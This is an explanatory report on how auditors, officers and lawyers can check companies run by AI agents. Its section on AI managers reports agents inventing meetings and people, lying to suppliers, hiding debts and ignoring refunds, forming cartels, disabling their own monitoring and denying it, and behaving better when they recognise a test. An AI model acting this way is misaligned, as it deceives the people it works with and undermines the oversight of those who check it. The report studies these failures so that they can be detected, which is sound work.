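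The improvement may not be real. EY attributes it to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) says the earlier trend would have produced a combined rate of 14 to 17 percent, and puts the odds that chance alone explains the drop to 8 percent at 1 in 14,000. The post suggests that inspections may have become more lenient because the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, but acknowledges that this is speculation. The calculation can't show whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient.

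The store is unlikely to hire one of the Big Four, so the results for smaller firms matter more. Across all firms the PCAOB inspected, the deficiency rate was 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters. At BDO and Grant Thornton, the most common deficiencies in 2025 were in testing estimates and the data or reports that auditors relied on for their other tests. Those tasks would be among the most important in auditing the store, because nearly every report there comes from the agent.

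The PCAOB inspects the auditors of listed companies and of brokers, so it would not inspect the store's audit. Private company audits fall under the AICPA's peer review programme, in which another accounting firm examines a selection of the auditor's work, normally once every three years.

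## What AI managers tell people who question them

Auditors have to question management, and at an AI-run company most of the answers come from the agent. The best evidence on how agents answer comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that lets AI agents run real and simulated businesses and publishes the results. The experiments described here record what agents wrote to suppliers, customers, rivals and supervisors. None included an auditor, so what an agent would tell an accountant is an inference. Andon Labs also has a commercial interest, because in September 2026 it opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets other people have agents run their businesses, but much of what it publishes about the agents is unflattering.

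### Luna and Andon Market

Andon Market opened in April 2026. Andon Labs gave its agent, Luna, a $100,000 budget, a credit card and the goal of making a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models. It handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves.

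People still do much of the legal work. The founders signed the three-year lease, and Andon Labs' staff approve significant purchases, as Moneywise reports. The shop's workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, according to Fortune (2026), so the company presumably handles payroll and payroll taxes too. Press coverage has focused on the stock and the staff. It is unclear who handles the store's permits and tax returns, or whether an accountant or lawyer has ever looked at its books.

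By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026, quoting the local news site SFGate). The known errors of Luna, the store's AI manager, are mostly harmless. It kept mistaking an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to pick it up. In August it moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the policy it wrote (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, 2026). Mona, the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove (Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026).

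An auditor who asked how much of the store Luna runs could get different answers from Luna and the store's clerk. When a reader of the forum Hacker News wanted logs that separated human decisions from AI ones, Luna replied in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's site, that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. The clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. Both accounts may be sincere, since Luna sees the orders while the clerk sees the shop floor. But an auditor who questioned only Luna might never learn that people approve the large purchases.

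In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said that it owns the store, a claim the lease would disprove. Luna also chose not to tell job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*.

### Project Vend and the meeting that never happened

Project Vend began in 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. They wanted to see whether a model could work for days or weeks without human help. The shop lost money in the project's first phase.

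Claudius also gave detailed accounts of things that had not happened. Anthropic reported that on 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next day, its internal notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. For a time, it also told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

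Later that year Anthropic tried newer models and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and the number of free items halved. But Anthropic reported that Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and that it tripled the number of refunds. A client might offer its auditor a supervising agent like Seymour as a second source of evidence, but the two agents' agreement adds little evidence if they share a model and records.

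Outsiders can also give an agent false information, which it may then repeat without recognizing that it is false. In December 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters talked the AI running a vending machine into giving away its entire stock. Andon Labs had supplied the machine's hardware and software.

These businesses have rarely made money. Andon Labs' seven vending machines in company offices had made more than $14,000 in sales by the summer of 2025 but no meaningful profit, despite regular human intervention, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In December 2026 the company began publishing results for real online businesses that AI models had come up with. The 15 listed in its *Make Me a Million-Bench* had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. Auditors treat losses like these as a pressure that can lead to fraud.

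### Lies to suppliers in Vending-Bench

Vending-Bench 2 is a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business. The agent is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its final bank balance, and the score is that balance averaged over several runs. In a second version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

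Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best recorded average in November 2026, at $16,484, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). That is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives for a strong human strategy. The table lists models whose conduct Andon Labs has described, along with their earnings.

| Model | Average final balance, as of September 2026 | False statements to suppliers |
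|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | None found |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | False claim about a competing quote |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Invented competing quotes |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | False claim about a competing price |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Invented price histories |

Models often misremember prices. To separate lies from these errors, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text in front of the model when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose.

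On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get, and the new supplier matched the false figure. On day 200 of another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as the prices of a distributor that it said had supplied it for months, though the relationship had lasted about three weeks.

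Most lies of this kind would leave the accounts correct. If an invented quote brings the price of a soda down to $1.00, the business pays $1.00 and records it. Hidden debts are a bigger problem for an auditor. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes. A real business that receives goods by mistake would usually have to return them or pay for them. Valid refund claims that a business ignores are also debts, and they may be missing from its books. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 refunded its customers a total of $8.54 over six games in the Arena. GPT-5.6 Sol gave back $655 and won anyway. The reasoning of Opus 5 in one game was that it could save money by leaving refund emails unanswered, with no obvious penalty.

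Agents have also given false answers about their own past conduct, which is closer to what an auditor would ask about. Futurism reported that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 steered its Arena rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Outside business, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which leading models, acting as agents, assisted fraud and mislabelled data.

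### What would expose a false answer

An honest mistake is hard to expose by questioning alone, because an agent that believes something false will probably repeat it however often the auditor asks. Luna recalled its policy on dismissals only after somebody reminded it, so if an auditor had asked about the policy a day earlier, Luna might have given a wrong answer without meaning to deceive. Auditors can use documents from outsiders to catch mistakes about purchases, payments and deliveries, but not about internal matters such as a staff policy. They can usually settle those by checking the agent's logs, because an honestly mistaken agent has no reason to hide anything in them.

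Questioning works better when the agent has invented an event, because the agent must then supply details that somebody can check. Claudius's story became absurd once it gave an address. A more capable model might invent a plausible address, so the auditor should contact the other people supposedly involved. Anybody at Andon Labs could have confirmed that no Sarah worked there.

In this case, it matters whether the auditor gets the complete record of Claudius's messages from the software vendor or a file that the agent wrote. The complete record would contain no conversation with Sarah. But Claudius's notes contained the imaginary meeting with the security staff, so an auditor who read only the notes would have found the false account confirmed.

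A lie that serves the agent's goal is the hardest to expose by questioning. The supplier that matched the false $1.00 price was in much the same position as an auditor, with a precise figure from a confident manager and no reason to doubt it. One invoice from the old supplier would have shown $1.35. But outsiders can confirm only what they know. A supplier that has shipped the same order twice without noticing will confirm a balance that is too low. To find the extra goods, the auditor would have to compare the invoices with a stock count or the delivery company's records.

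Logs are the strongest evidence of this kind of lie, and Andon Labs' definition depends on them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. This weakens the part of the definition that looks for intent in the reasoning. The other part still works, because the logs show which figures the agent had available when it wrote something different. An auditor's software could compare those figures with every email in which the agent states a price or a balance, so that a person would only need to read the mismatches.

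A lawyer who must inquire into the facts before filing a claim has the same problem. If a client's agent says a supplier promised a refund by phone, the lawyer should ask for the recording or call the supplier.

### Better results from newer models

Some newer models have behaved much better. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra "never lied", although it earned more than any other model tested by September 2026. OpenAI also tested whether models would exceed their assignment when a task was difficult or impossible. Its *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the released product's safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers.

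Honesty is not always profitable in these tests. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception by that model, only some price-fixing. But the model earned much less than its predecessors and wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. Still, Astra's result means an owner who wants profit does not have to choose a model that lies.

The improvement has not been steady either. Claude Fable 5, released after Opus 4.8, again told a supplier about a competing quote that did not exist. GPT-6 Sol, from the same generation as Astra, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers. An agent's record of truthful answers, like its record of carrying out plans, is therefore weaker evidence once the vendor has replaced the model.

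Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs speculates that what the model is willing to do depends less on how harmful an act is than on how easily someone could detect it. If so, an agent would tend to be truthful about the bank balance, which the auditor will check with the bank, and less truthful about matters that leave no outside record, such as whether it intends to carry out the store's plan to cut costs.

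Good test results are also less reliable because models increasingly recognise tests. Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the research paper on Vending-Bench, mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake, 新智元 reports. It finished twelfth with $9,628, partly because it avoided risks.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) measured how often models take a forbidden shortcut in programming tasks that tempt them to. Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 percent against 53). Peralice calls the findings very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. In other tasks, Fable 5.2 seemed almost perfectly honest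 until peralice compared its descriptions of its solutions with the code. The descriptions gave slightly different numbers, and the differences were large enough to matter.

Anthropic's own audit of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, supports the same conclusion. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the model's awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice it made. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

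Audits are announced in advance, so an agent like Fable 5.2 might answer the auditor truthfully and keep deceiving suppliers for the rest of the year. It might also answer truthfully about everything except what it did before the auditor arrived. Emails and logs from the months before the audit are therefore better evidence of its behavior than anything it writes during the audit. However, some models in Vending-Bench justified their misconduct on the grounds that no real person would suffer. They might behave better in a real business than in a simulated one, but there is too little evidence from real shops to tell.

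### Human managers lie too

Many companies besides Wirecard have been accused of misleading their auditors. The SEC alleged in 2003 that accounting staff at HealthSouth, an American healthcare company, had designed false entries to escape the auditors' notice and kept some below the size that the auditors examined. By that account, the staff had learned how the auditors worked, like a model that detects a test. The experiments with AI managers don't include human managers who faced the same temptations, so they can't show whether AI or human managers lie more.

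Human managers risk more than AI agents do by misleading an auditor, because federal rules forbid officers and directors of listed companies to do so. But human managers can hide a fraud more easily, because they leave fewer records.

Agents also differ from people because many companies can have, in effect, the same manager. If an auditor catches the store's agent hiding duplicate shipments, the audit firm should recheck every other client whose agent runs on the same model. The duty of confidentiality limits what it may tell the auditors of other companies.

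## Internal controls, officers' certificates and SOC reports

The private store can choose how much outside checking to accept until a lender asks for more, but a company listed on an American exchange has less choice. If a listed distributor with $2 billion in annual sales hands its purchasing, pricing and bookkeeping to AI agents, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act still requires its chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports every quarter. Management must also assess once a year whether its controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls.

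### What the chief executive and finance chief certify

Section 302 of the Act requires both officers to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed it, that "based on the officer's knowledge" it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also accept responsibility for the internal controls. They confirm that they designed these controls so that others in the company bring material information to the officers, and that they have evaluated whether the controls work.

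Section 906 adds a separate certificate, backed by criminal penalties, as Dorsey & Whitney's *Sarbanes-Oxley Update* (2002) explains. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that falls short of the law faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. For a wilful violation, the limits are $5 million and twenty years.

An officer who signs either certificate is supposed to know something about the accounts. In an ordinary company the finance chief asks the controller, who asks the purchasing manager, and many companies make these managers sign smaller certificates of their own. At the distributor an agent does the managers' work, so the officers rely partly on information from software when they certify, much as the store's owner would when signing a representation letter.

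An officer who asks nothing can truthfully claim to know of no falsehood in the company's report. Prosecutors under section 906 would have to prove that the officer knew the report was deficient, although courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. At an AI-run company, the statements about controls are the more demanding part of the section 302 certificate, because they are not limited to what the officer knows. An officer who has not examined how anyone checks the agents' work cannot honestly certify having evaluated the controls.

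The officers must also tell the auditor and the audit committee about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. An agent is not an employee, and is probably not "management" as Congress meant the term in 2002. If an agent forged delivery notes, an officer might therefore argue that this duty did not apply, though a cautious officer would report the forgery anyway.

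Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020) reviewed five years of SEC cases and found the agency reluctant to pursue violations of section 302 without an underlying fraud or a significant accounting irregularity. An officer who signs without checking therefore risks little if the accounts turn out to be right. Officers can also refuse to sign. Faegre Drinker's *CEOs and CFOs Required to Certify SEC Reports* notes that the Act sets no criminal penalty for failing to certify, but expects significant consequences in the market. Investors would want to know why the officer refused, and if the reason was that nobody could explain the agent's entries, that would be a useful warning.

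### An agent that approves invoices

Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting at the end of each financial year. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes this control as providing reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable and follow accounting principles. Most companies assess themselves against a framework from COSO, a body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. The auditor follows the PCAOB's *AS 2201* and must use the same framework as management. *AS 2201* defines internal control as a process that the chief executive and chief financial officer design or supervise, so they cannot leave the design to an agent without supervising it.

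*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (COSO, 2026) applies COSO's internal control framework to AI, including agents. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes this guidance from COSO's authoritative frameworks.

Suppose one of the distributor's agents approves supplier invoices up to $25,000. It compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and approves it if all three match. In a year it approves 380,000 invoices worth $600 million, while people approve the larger ones. The auditor regards a misstatement of $10 million as material.

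Under AS 2201, the auditor first checks whether the control's design would prevent or detect material errors and fraud if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. Here a supplier could get around the limit by splitting a $60,000 bill into three. The comparison also proves little if the agent writes the delivery records. And if the limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, the agent may misread or ignore it, so the payment system should independently hold any payment above $25,000 until a person approves it. In a similar example from COSO, an agent posts entries automatically only when its confidence exceeds a tested threshold. Everything else goes to a person, and several people must approve any change to the threshold.

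Under COSO's guidance, management still relies on the AI agent if an employee approves entries after looking only at the agent's output. The company must then document the agent's instructions, settings and model version. It may need less evidence about the agent if the employee repeats the agent's comparison for all or a sample of the invoices.

Next, the auditor usually does a walkthrough, following a transaction from its origin to the ledger and asking the staff at each important step what the procedures require. The distributor's agent will probably recite the procedures perfectly, which shows only that it has read them. AS 2201 ranks questioning as the weakest test of a control and repeating the control as the strongest. Repeating it is easy here, because the auditor can give a copy of the agent some past invoices with altered quantities or invented suppliers and see which ones it approves.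 Some models behave better when they recognise a test, so the auditor should also examine real approvals from earlier in the year.

The number of tests an auditor needs depends partly on whether the agent behaves more like a clerk or a program. AS 2201 generally treats an automated control as lower risk than one performed by a person, if the company's general computer controls work. Auditors often test an automated control only once for each type of transaction, but one test is not enough for an agent that may treat identical invoices differently.

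If an agent wrongly approves a certain kind of false invoice 10 percent of the time, a single test with one such invoice has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. The auditor would need 29 tests for a 95 percent chance of finding it, so testing an agent about as often as a human clerk is safer.

Under AS 2201, a control can have some exceptions and still be effective, so one wrong approval does not make the control ineffective. COSO expects companies to move from pass or fail towards acceptable ranges for several measures, such as accuracy and data leakage. The distributor should set these ranges before it sees the results, because otherwise it could call any error rate acceptable.

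### Two copies of the same model

To keep duties separate, the distributor could have one agent request purchases and another approve them, but both might run on the same model.

If two reviewers each miss 5 percent of 1,000 false invoices and their mistakes are independent, two or three invoices will get past both. If the reviewers are copies of one model and overlook the same invoices, 50 will get through, and the second copy will have added nothing. With real copies, the number would probably fall in between, since they may have different instructions and see different documents. But if a sentence hidden in a supplier's invoice misleads one copy, it will often mislead the other.

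COSO recommends that the people who configure an AI system not be the ones who approve or review its output. It also lists comparing results with those of an independent model or a conventional algorithm as a possible check. For invoices, a simple program that compares quantities and prices would be a better second check than another copy of the agent. AS 2201 lets small companies with few accounting staff use alternatives to separating duties if those alternatives work. A distributor of this size that has replaced its staff with agents has a weaker case for the same leniency.

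### When the vendor updates the model

AS 2201 allows auditors to "benchmark" fully automated controls. After testing a control once, the auditor can rely on it in later years without repeating the test, as long as general computer controls remain effective and the control has not changed. According to the standard, this works especially well for purchased software that is unlikely to change.

An AI agent is also purchased software, but its vendor may change the model several times a year. COSO advises companies to reassess the risks before a change takes effect and suggests that contracts may need to require the vendor to give notice. In one of its examples, a vendor's update made a contract-reading tool less accurate, and the company went back to the old version within 24 hours. The distributor could ask its vendor to keep one model version available for the whole financial year. This would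 make benchmarking more plausible, though it would not stop the agent from treating identical invoices differently.

An update late in the year is awkward because the auditor's opinion describes the controls on the last day of the financial year, and a new control must have operated long enough to test. If the vendor replaces the model on 10 December, the distributor's agent would approve about 22,000 invoices in the three weeks before year-end, which is plenty for a sample. But the auditor could learn much less about tasks that the new model performs only once a quarter.

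### When a flaw becomes a material weakness

Under AS 2201, the severity of a flaw in a company's controls depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large the misstatement could be. It does not depend on whether a misstatement has occurred, so a company can have a material weakness even if its accounts are correct.

| Grade | Definition in AS 2201 | Example at the distributor | Who must learn of it |
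|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The control does not let the company prevent or detect misstatements in time | The agent sometimes approves invoices without a delivery record, but staff find nearly all of them within days | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee the accounts | The agent wrongly approves 0.5 percent of invoices by value, or $3 million a year, and no other control catches them | Management and the audit committee |
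| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time | Anyone in purchasing can raise the agent's limit, and nobody reviews the changes or the payments | Management, the audit committee and investors |

Classifying a deficiency requires judgement. If an unnoticed model update could raise the error rate from 0.5 to 2 percent, the possible misstatement grows to $12 million, and the significant deficiency in the table could become a material weakness. But a wrong approval does not always make the accounts wrong. If the distributor overpays for goods that arrived, its books still accurately show what it paid, whereas if it pays for goods that never arrived, they show stock that does not exist. A careful stock count by people could catch this, and the auditor can take the count into account if it is precise enough to find a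 material error.

If there is a material weakness, the auditor must issue an adverse opinion on the controls. This warns investors, but it does not by itself stop the company from using the agent, and the accounts can still receive a clean opinion.

Small and recently listed companies do not need this opinion, and in May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt many more. A company would need it only if its shares held by outsiders had been worth at least $2 billion for two consecutive years, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* gives the SEC's estimate that 80.8 percent of companies filing on domestic forms would be exempt, though they represent only 6.5 percent of the market by value. The law professor Georgiev (2026) objects that the proposal would turn relief that Congress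 meant to be temporary into the permanent default.

The distributor could easily fall below the new threshold. Its officers would still sign their certificates, management would assess the controls, and the auditor would audit the accounts, but nobody outside the company would have to give an opinion on the agent's controls. Internal auditors could test the agent throughout the year, but Cohn (2026) reports in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* that the New York Stock Exchange has proposed giving newly listed companies more time, up to five years, to set up internal audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors opposes the proposal.

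### What a SOC report on the AI vendor covers

The distributor's agent runs on an outside vendor's model, and the distributor's auditor usually cannot inspect the vendor's systems. Companies have long had the same problem with payroll firms and data centres. Accountants address it with System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, for which one accounting firm examines the vendor's controls for the benefit of all the vendor's customers.

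A SOC 1 report covers a vendor's controls that matter to its customers' financial reporting, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. A SOC 2 report covers the security, availability and processing integrity of the vendor's systems, and the confidentiality and privacy of the data in them. A SOC 3 report covers the same subjects but is meant for general use. SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports each come in two types. Type I describes the controls and judges their design on a particular date, while Type II also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

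A SOC 1 Type II report would be the most useful document for the invoice control because it includes tests of the vendor's controls. Under AS 2201, a report without such tests is no evidence that the controls worked. AI vendors commonly offer SOC 2 reports, because many customers worry most about their data. A SOC 2 report may give the distributor good reason to believe that strangers can't read its invoices, but it does not show whether the agent approves the right ones. The optional "processing integrity" category may not help either, because the vendor's stated objective may be only to return a complete response to each request.

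Another gap arises when several firms supply one service. The distributor might buy invoice software from a firm that uses another company's model, and the software firm's SOC report can exclude the model company's controls. The report may also assume that customers have their own controls, such as limits on who can change the agent's instructions, and the auditor has to check that the distributor has them. If the report covers the period to 30 September and the distributor's year ends on 31 December, the auditor must ask what changed in those three months, including whether the vendor replaced the model.

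AS 2201 also tells auditors to inquire into the reputation, competence and independence of whoever signed the report.

### The allegations against Delve

Allegations against Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, made this last question more pressing in 2026. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that Delve had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million. In *Delve*, anonymous former customers writing as DeepDelver allege that the platform gave clients fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and that auditors signed off anyway.

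Their main evidence is a leaked spreadsheet containing hundreds of client reports. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) cites an analysis that found nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type II reports had the same auditor's conclusion, word for word, including a sentence with a missing word. The accusers also say some conclusions existed before the period under examination had ended. Both publications' accounts rely on the same spreadsheet, so they do not independently confirm the allegations.

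Delve denies faking reports. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company does not conduct audits or issue reports, and that its platform collects information and helps customers meet compliance requirements.

The identical wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because auditors use standard language for their conclusions. A repeated typing error shows that people copied a template, but they may still have done the tests. The allegation about timing is more serious because no auditor can honestly report on a period that has not finished. Delve's reply does not settle the matter, because outside auditors could have issued the reports without examining the evidence before they signed.

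A customer who receives one SOC 2 report cannot see that hundreds of others look the same. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing teams that demand the report, receive it and move on. The AICPA has issued guidance to help its peer reviewers identify risks in SOC 2 work, the Journal of Accountancy reports. Peer reviewers can notice copying more easily than customers because they can compare several of a firm's reports.

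### Certifying the agent itself

An accountant can also attest to a claim about an AI system, for example that an agent never approves an invoice above its limit. ISAE 3000 is the IAASB's general standard for assurance on subjects other than historical accounts. American accountants use the AICPA's attestation standards, which the AICPA has proposed to revise, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement*. Both require suitable criteria, meaning that different competent practitioners could apply them and reach reasonably similar conclusions. The claim that an agent is trustworthy is too vague to meet that requirement.

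The Journal of Accountancy reports that no comprehensive set of criteria for AI exists yet. Accountants can use the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but both mainly concern how an organisation governs its AI. The accounting firm Sensiba points out that ISO 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. This is correct, since a well-managed company can deploy a bad agent, though Sensiba has an interest in saying so because it is adding a competing standard, AIUC-1, to its services.

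The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and accountability (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). Zeltser thinks its weight will depend on its structure, governance and acceptance in the market. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched an assurance certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

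AIUC also offers insurance for AI agents, which could improve its incentives. In Coffee's terms, L is larger for a certifier that has to pay when an agent it certified causes harm. But this applies only to losses that AIUC bears itself. AIUC also still earns money from companies that want certificates.

The large accounting firms have also entered this market. PwC (2025) launched a service called Assurance for AI in the United States in June 2025, and its British firm followed in July. KPMG obtained AIUC-1 certification for one of its own agents, which interviews staff about their expertise. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risks.

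The client's influence over the scope is a weakness in all these services. An executive at an accounting software company told the Journal of Accountancy that vendors must first consider their own risks and what they want to guard against, and that their answers later help determine the criteria. She calls this "scope negotiation". Some negotiation is unavoidable, because an agent that books holidays needs different tests from one that pays suppliers. But a vendor could leave out the risks its agent handles worst, so a customer has to read the scope before relying on the conclusion.

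The person who signs doesn't always need an accountant's licence. In the United States, only licensed accountants may issue reports under the AICPA's attestation standards, but ISAE 3000 also allows other practitioners if they follow ethical and quality rules at least as demanding as those for accountants. Accredited certification bodies issue ISO 42001 certificates, and firms authorised by AIUC conduct AIUC-1 audits. Schellman, which specialises in security audits, does both. A certifier without a professional licence can lose its accreditation, but that usually ends only one line of its business.

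An accounting licence does not make its holder competent to judge an AI agent. The Journal of Accountancy says the team needs to understand computer code, data security, and how to test and monitor the system after deployment. An EY executive recommends pairing auditors with IT specialists. With that help, an accountant can reasonably check whether the vendor restricted the agent's permissions, recorded every model change and reported all its test results. It is much harder to judge whether the tests resemble the situations the agent will meet, or whether the agent behaved differently because it recognised the tests.

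COSO lists independent certification as one way to support a control, so the distributor could use an AIUC-1 certificate as part of its evidence. It would still have to check which model version the certifier tested and whether the tests included invoices that a supplier had split to stay under $25,000.

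## The company lawyer who takes instructions from an AI agent

Auditors mostly examine what a company has already done, but companies often consult lawyers before acting. A lawyer may therefore hear of an unlawful plan while somebody can still stop it. At an AI-run company, the lawyer will probably hear of it from the AI agent.

American lawyers follow the ethics rules of the state that licensed them. Most states base theirs on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), which have no force until a state adopts them. Under the ABA's *Rule 1.13* (2023), a company's lawyer represents the organisation itself, "acting through its duly authorized constituents". These are normally its directors, officers, employees and shareholders.

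### Whether an agent can instruct the lawyer

An AI agent is probably not a constituent. The North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* defines the constituents of organisations other than corporations as those in equivalent positions "held by persons". In law, "person" often includes a company, so one company can be a constituent of another, but software is not a legal person.

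However, who has authority to act for a company depends on company law. If Bayern is right that an LLC's operating agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's decisions, the agent might have that authority without being a constituent. Lawyers could also treat the agent as passing on the owner's instructions. For example, if the owner of the online store has decided to pursue every unpaid refund, the agent only tells the lawyer which supplier owes one.

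This approach doesn't work when a decision requires the client's informed consent, which the Model Rules define as agreement by "a person" after the lawyer has explained the risks and alternatives. Suppose the store wants to sue its AI vendor, which the same lawyer represents in other matters. The agent could write a fluent waiver of the conflict, but it runs on the vendor's model, and the lawyer could hardly rely on its consent. The owner would have to decide. If no person has authority over the agent, the lawyer should turn down any work that needs a waiver.

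If a lawyer wants to represent both the owner and the company, and this requires the company's consent, Rule 1.13 requires that consent to come from either the shareholders or a suitable official other than the owner. A sole owner is the only shareholder, so he can consent for both himself and the company.

A careful lawyer would ask the owner to sign an engagement letter listing the instructions that the agent may give. The letter could let the agent order routine demand letters but leave settlements, conflict waivers and safety problems to the owner. It should also explain how to contact the owner directly. ABA Formal Opinion 514 says that lawyers generally advise an organisation through its authorised constituents, according to Fishman Haygood's *ABA Issues Formal Opinion for Lawyers Advising Organizational Clients*. A lawyer who warns only the agent may not have advised the client.

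The North Carolina State Bar says a company's lawyer must ordinarily accept decisions about policy and operations, even ones "entailing serious risk". If the agent decides to spend the year's advertising budget in a week, the lawyer can object but has no duty to stop it.

### Inquiry before and during the work

Model Rule 1.2(d) prohibits lawyers from helping a client do something the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 491* (2020) explains that a lawyer who deliberately avoids the facts may count as knowing them. If the facts a lawyer already has make it highly probable that the client wants help with a crime or fraud, the lawyer must inquire further. But if an agent sends the lawyer only tidy summaries, the lawyer may never have enough facts to trigger this duty.

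In August 2023 the ABA amended Model Rule 1.16 to require lawyers to "inquire into and assess the facts and circumstances of each representation", both before accepting it and while it continues. If lawyers have explained the limits on what they can do and the client persists in using their services for a crime or fraud, they must decline or withdraw.

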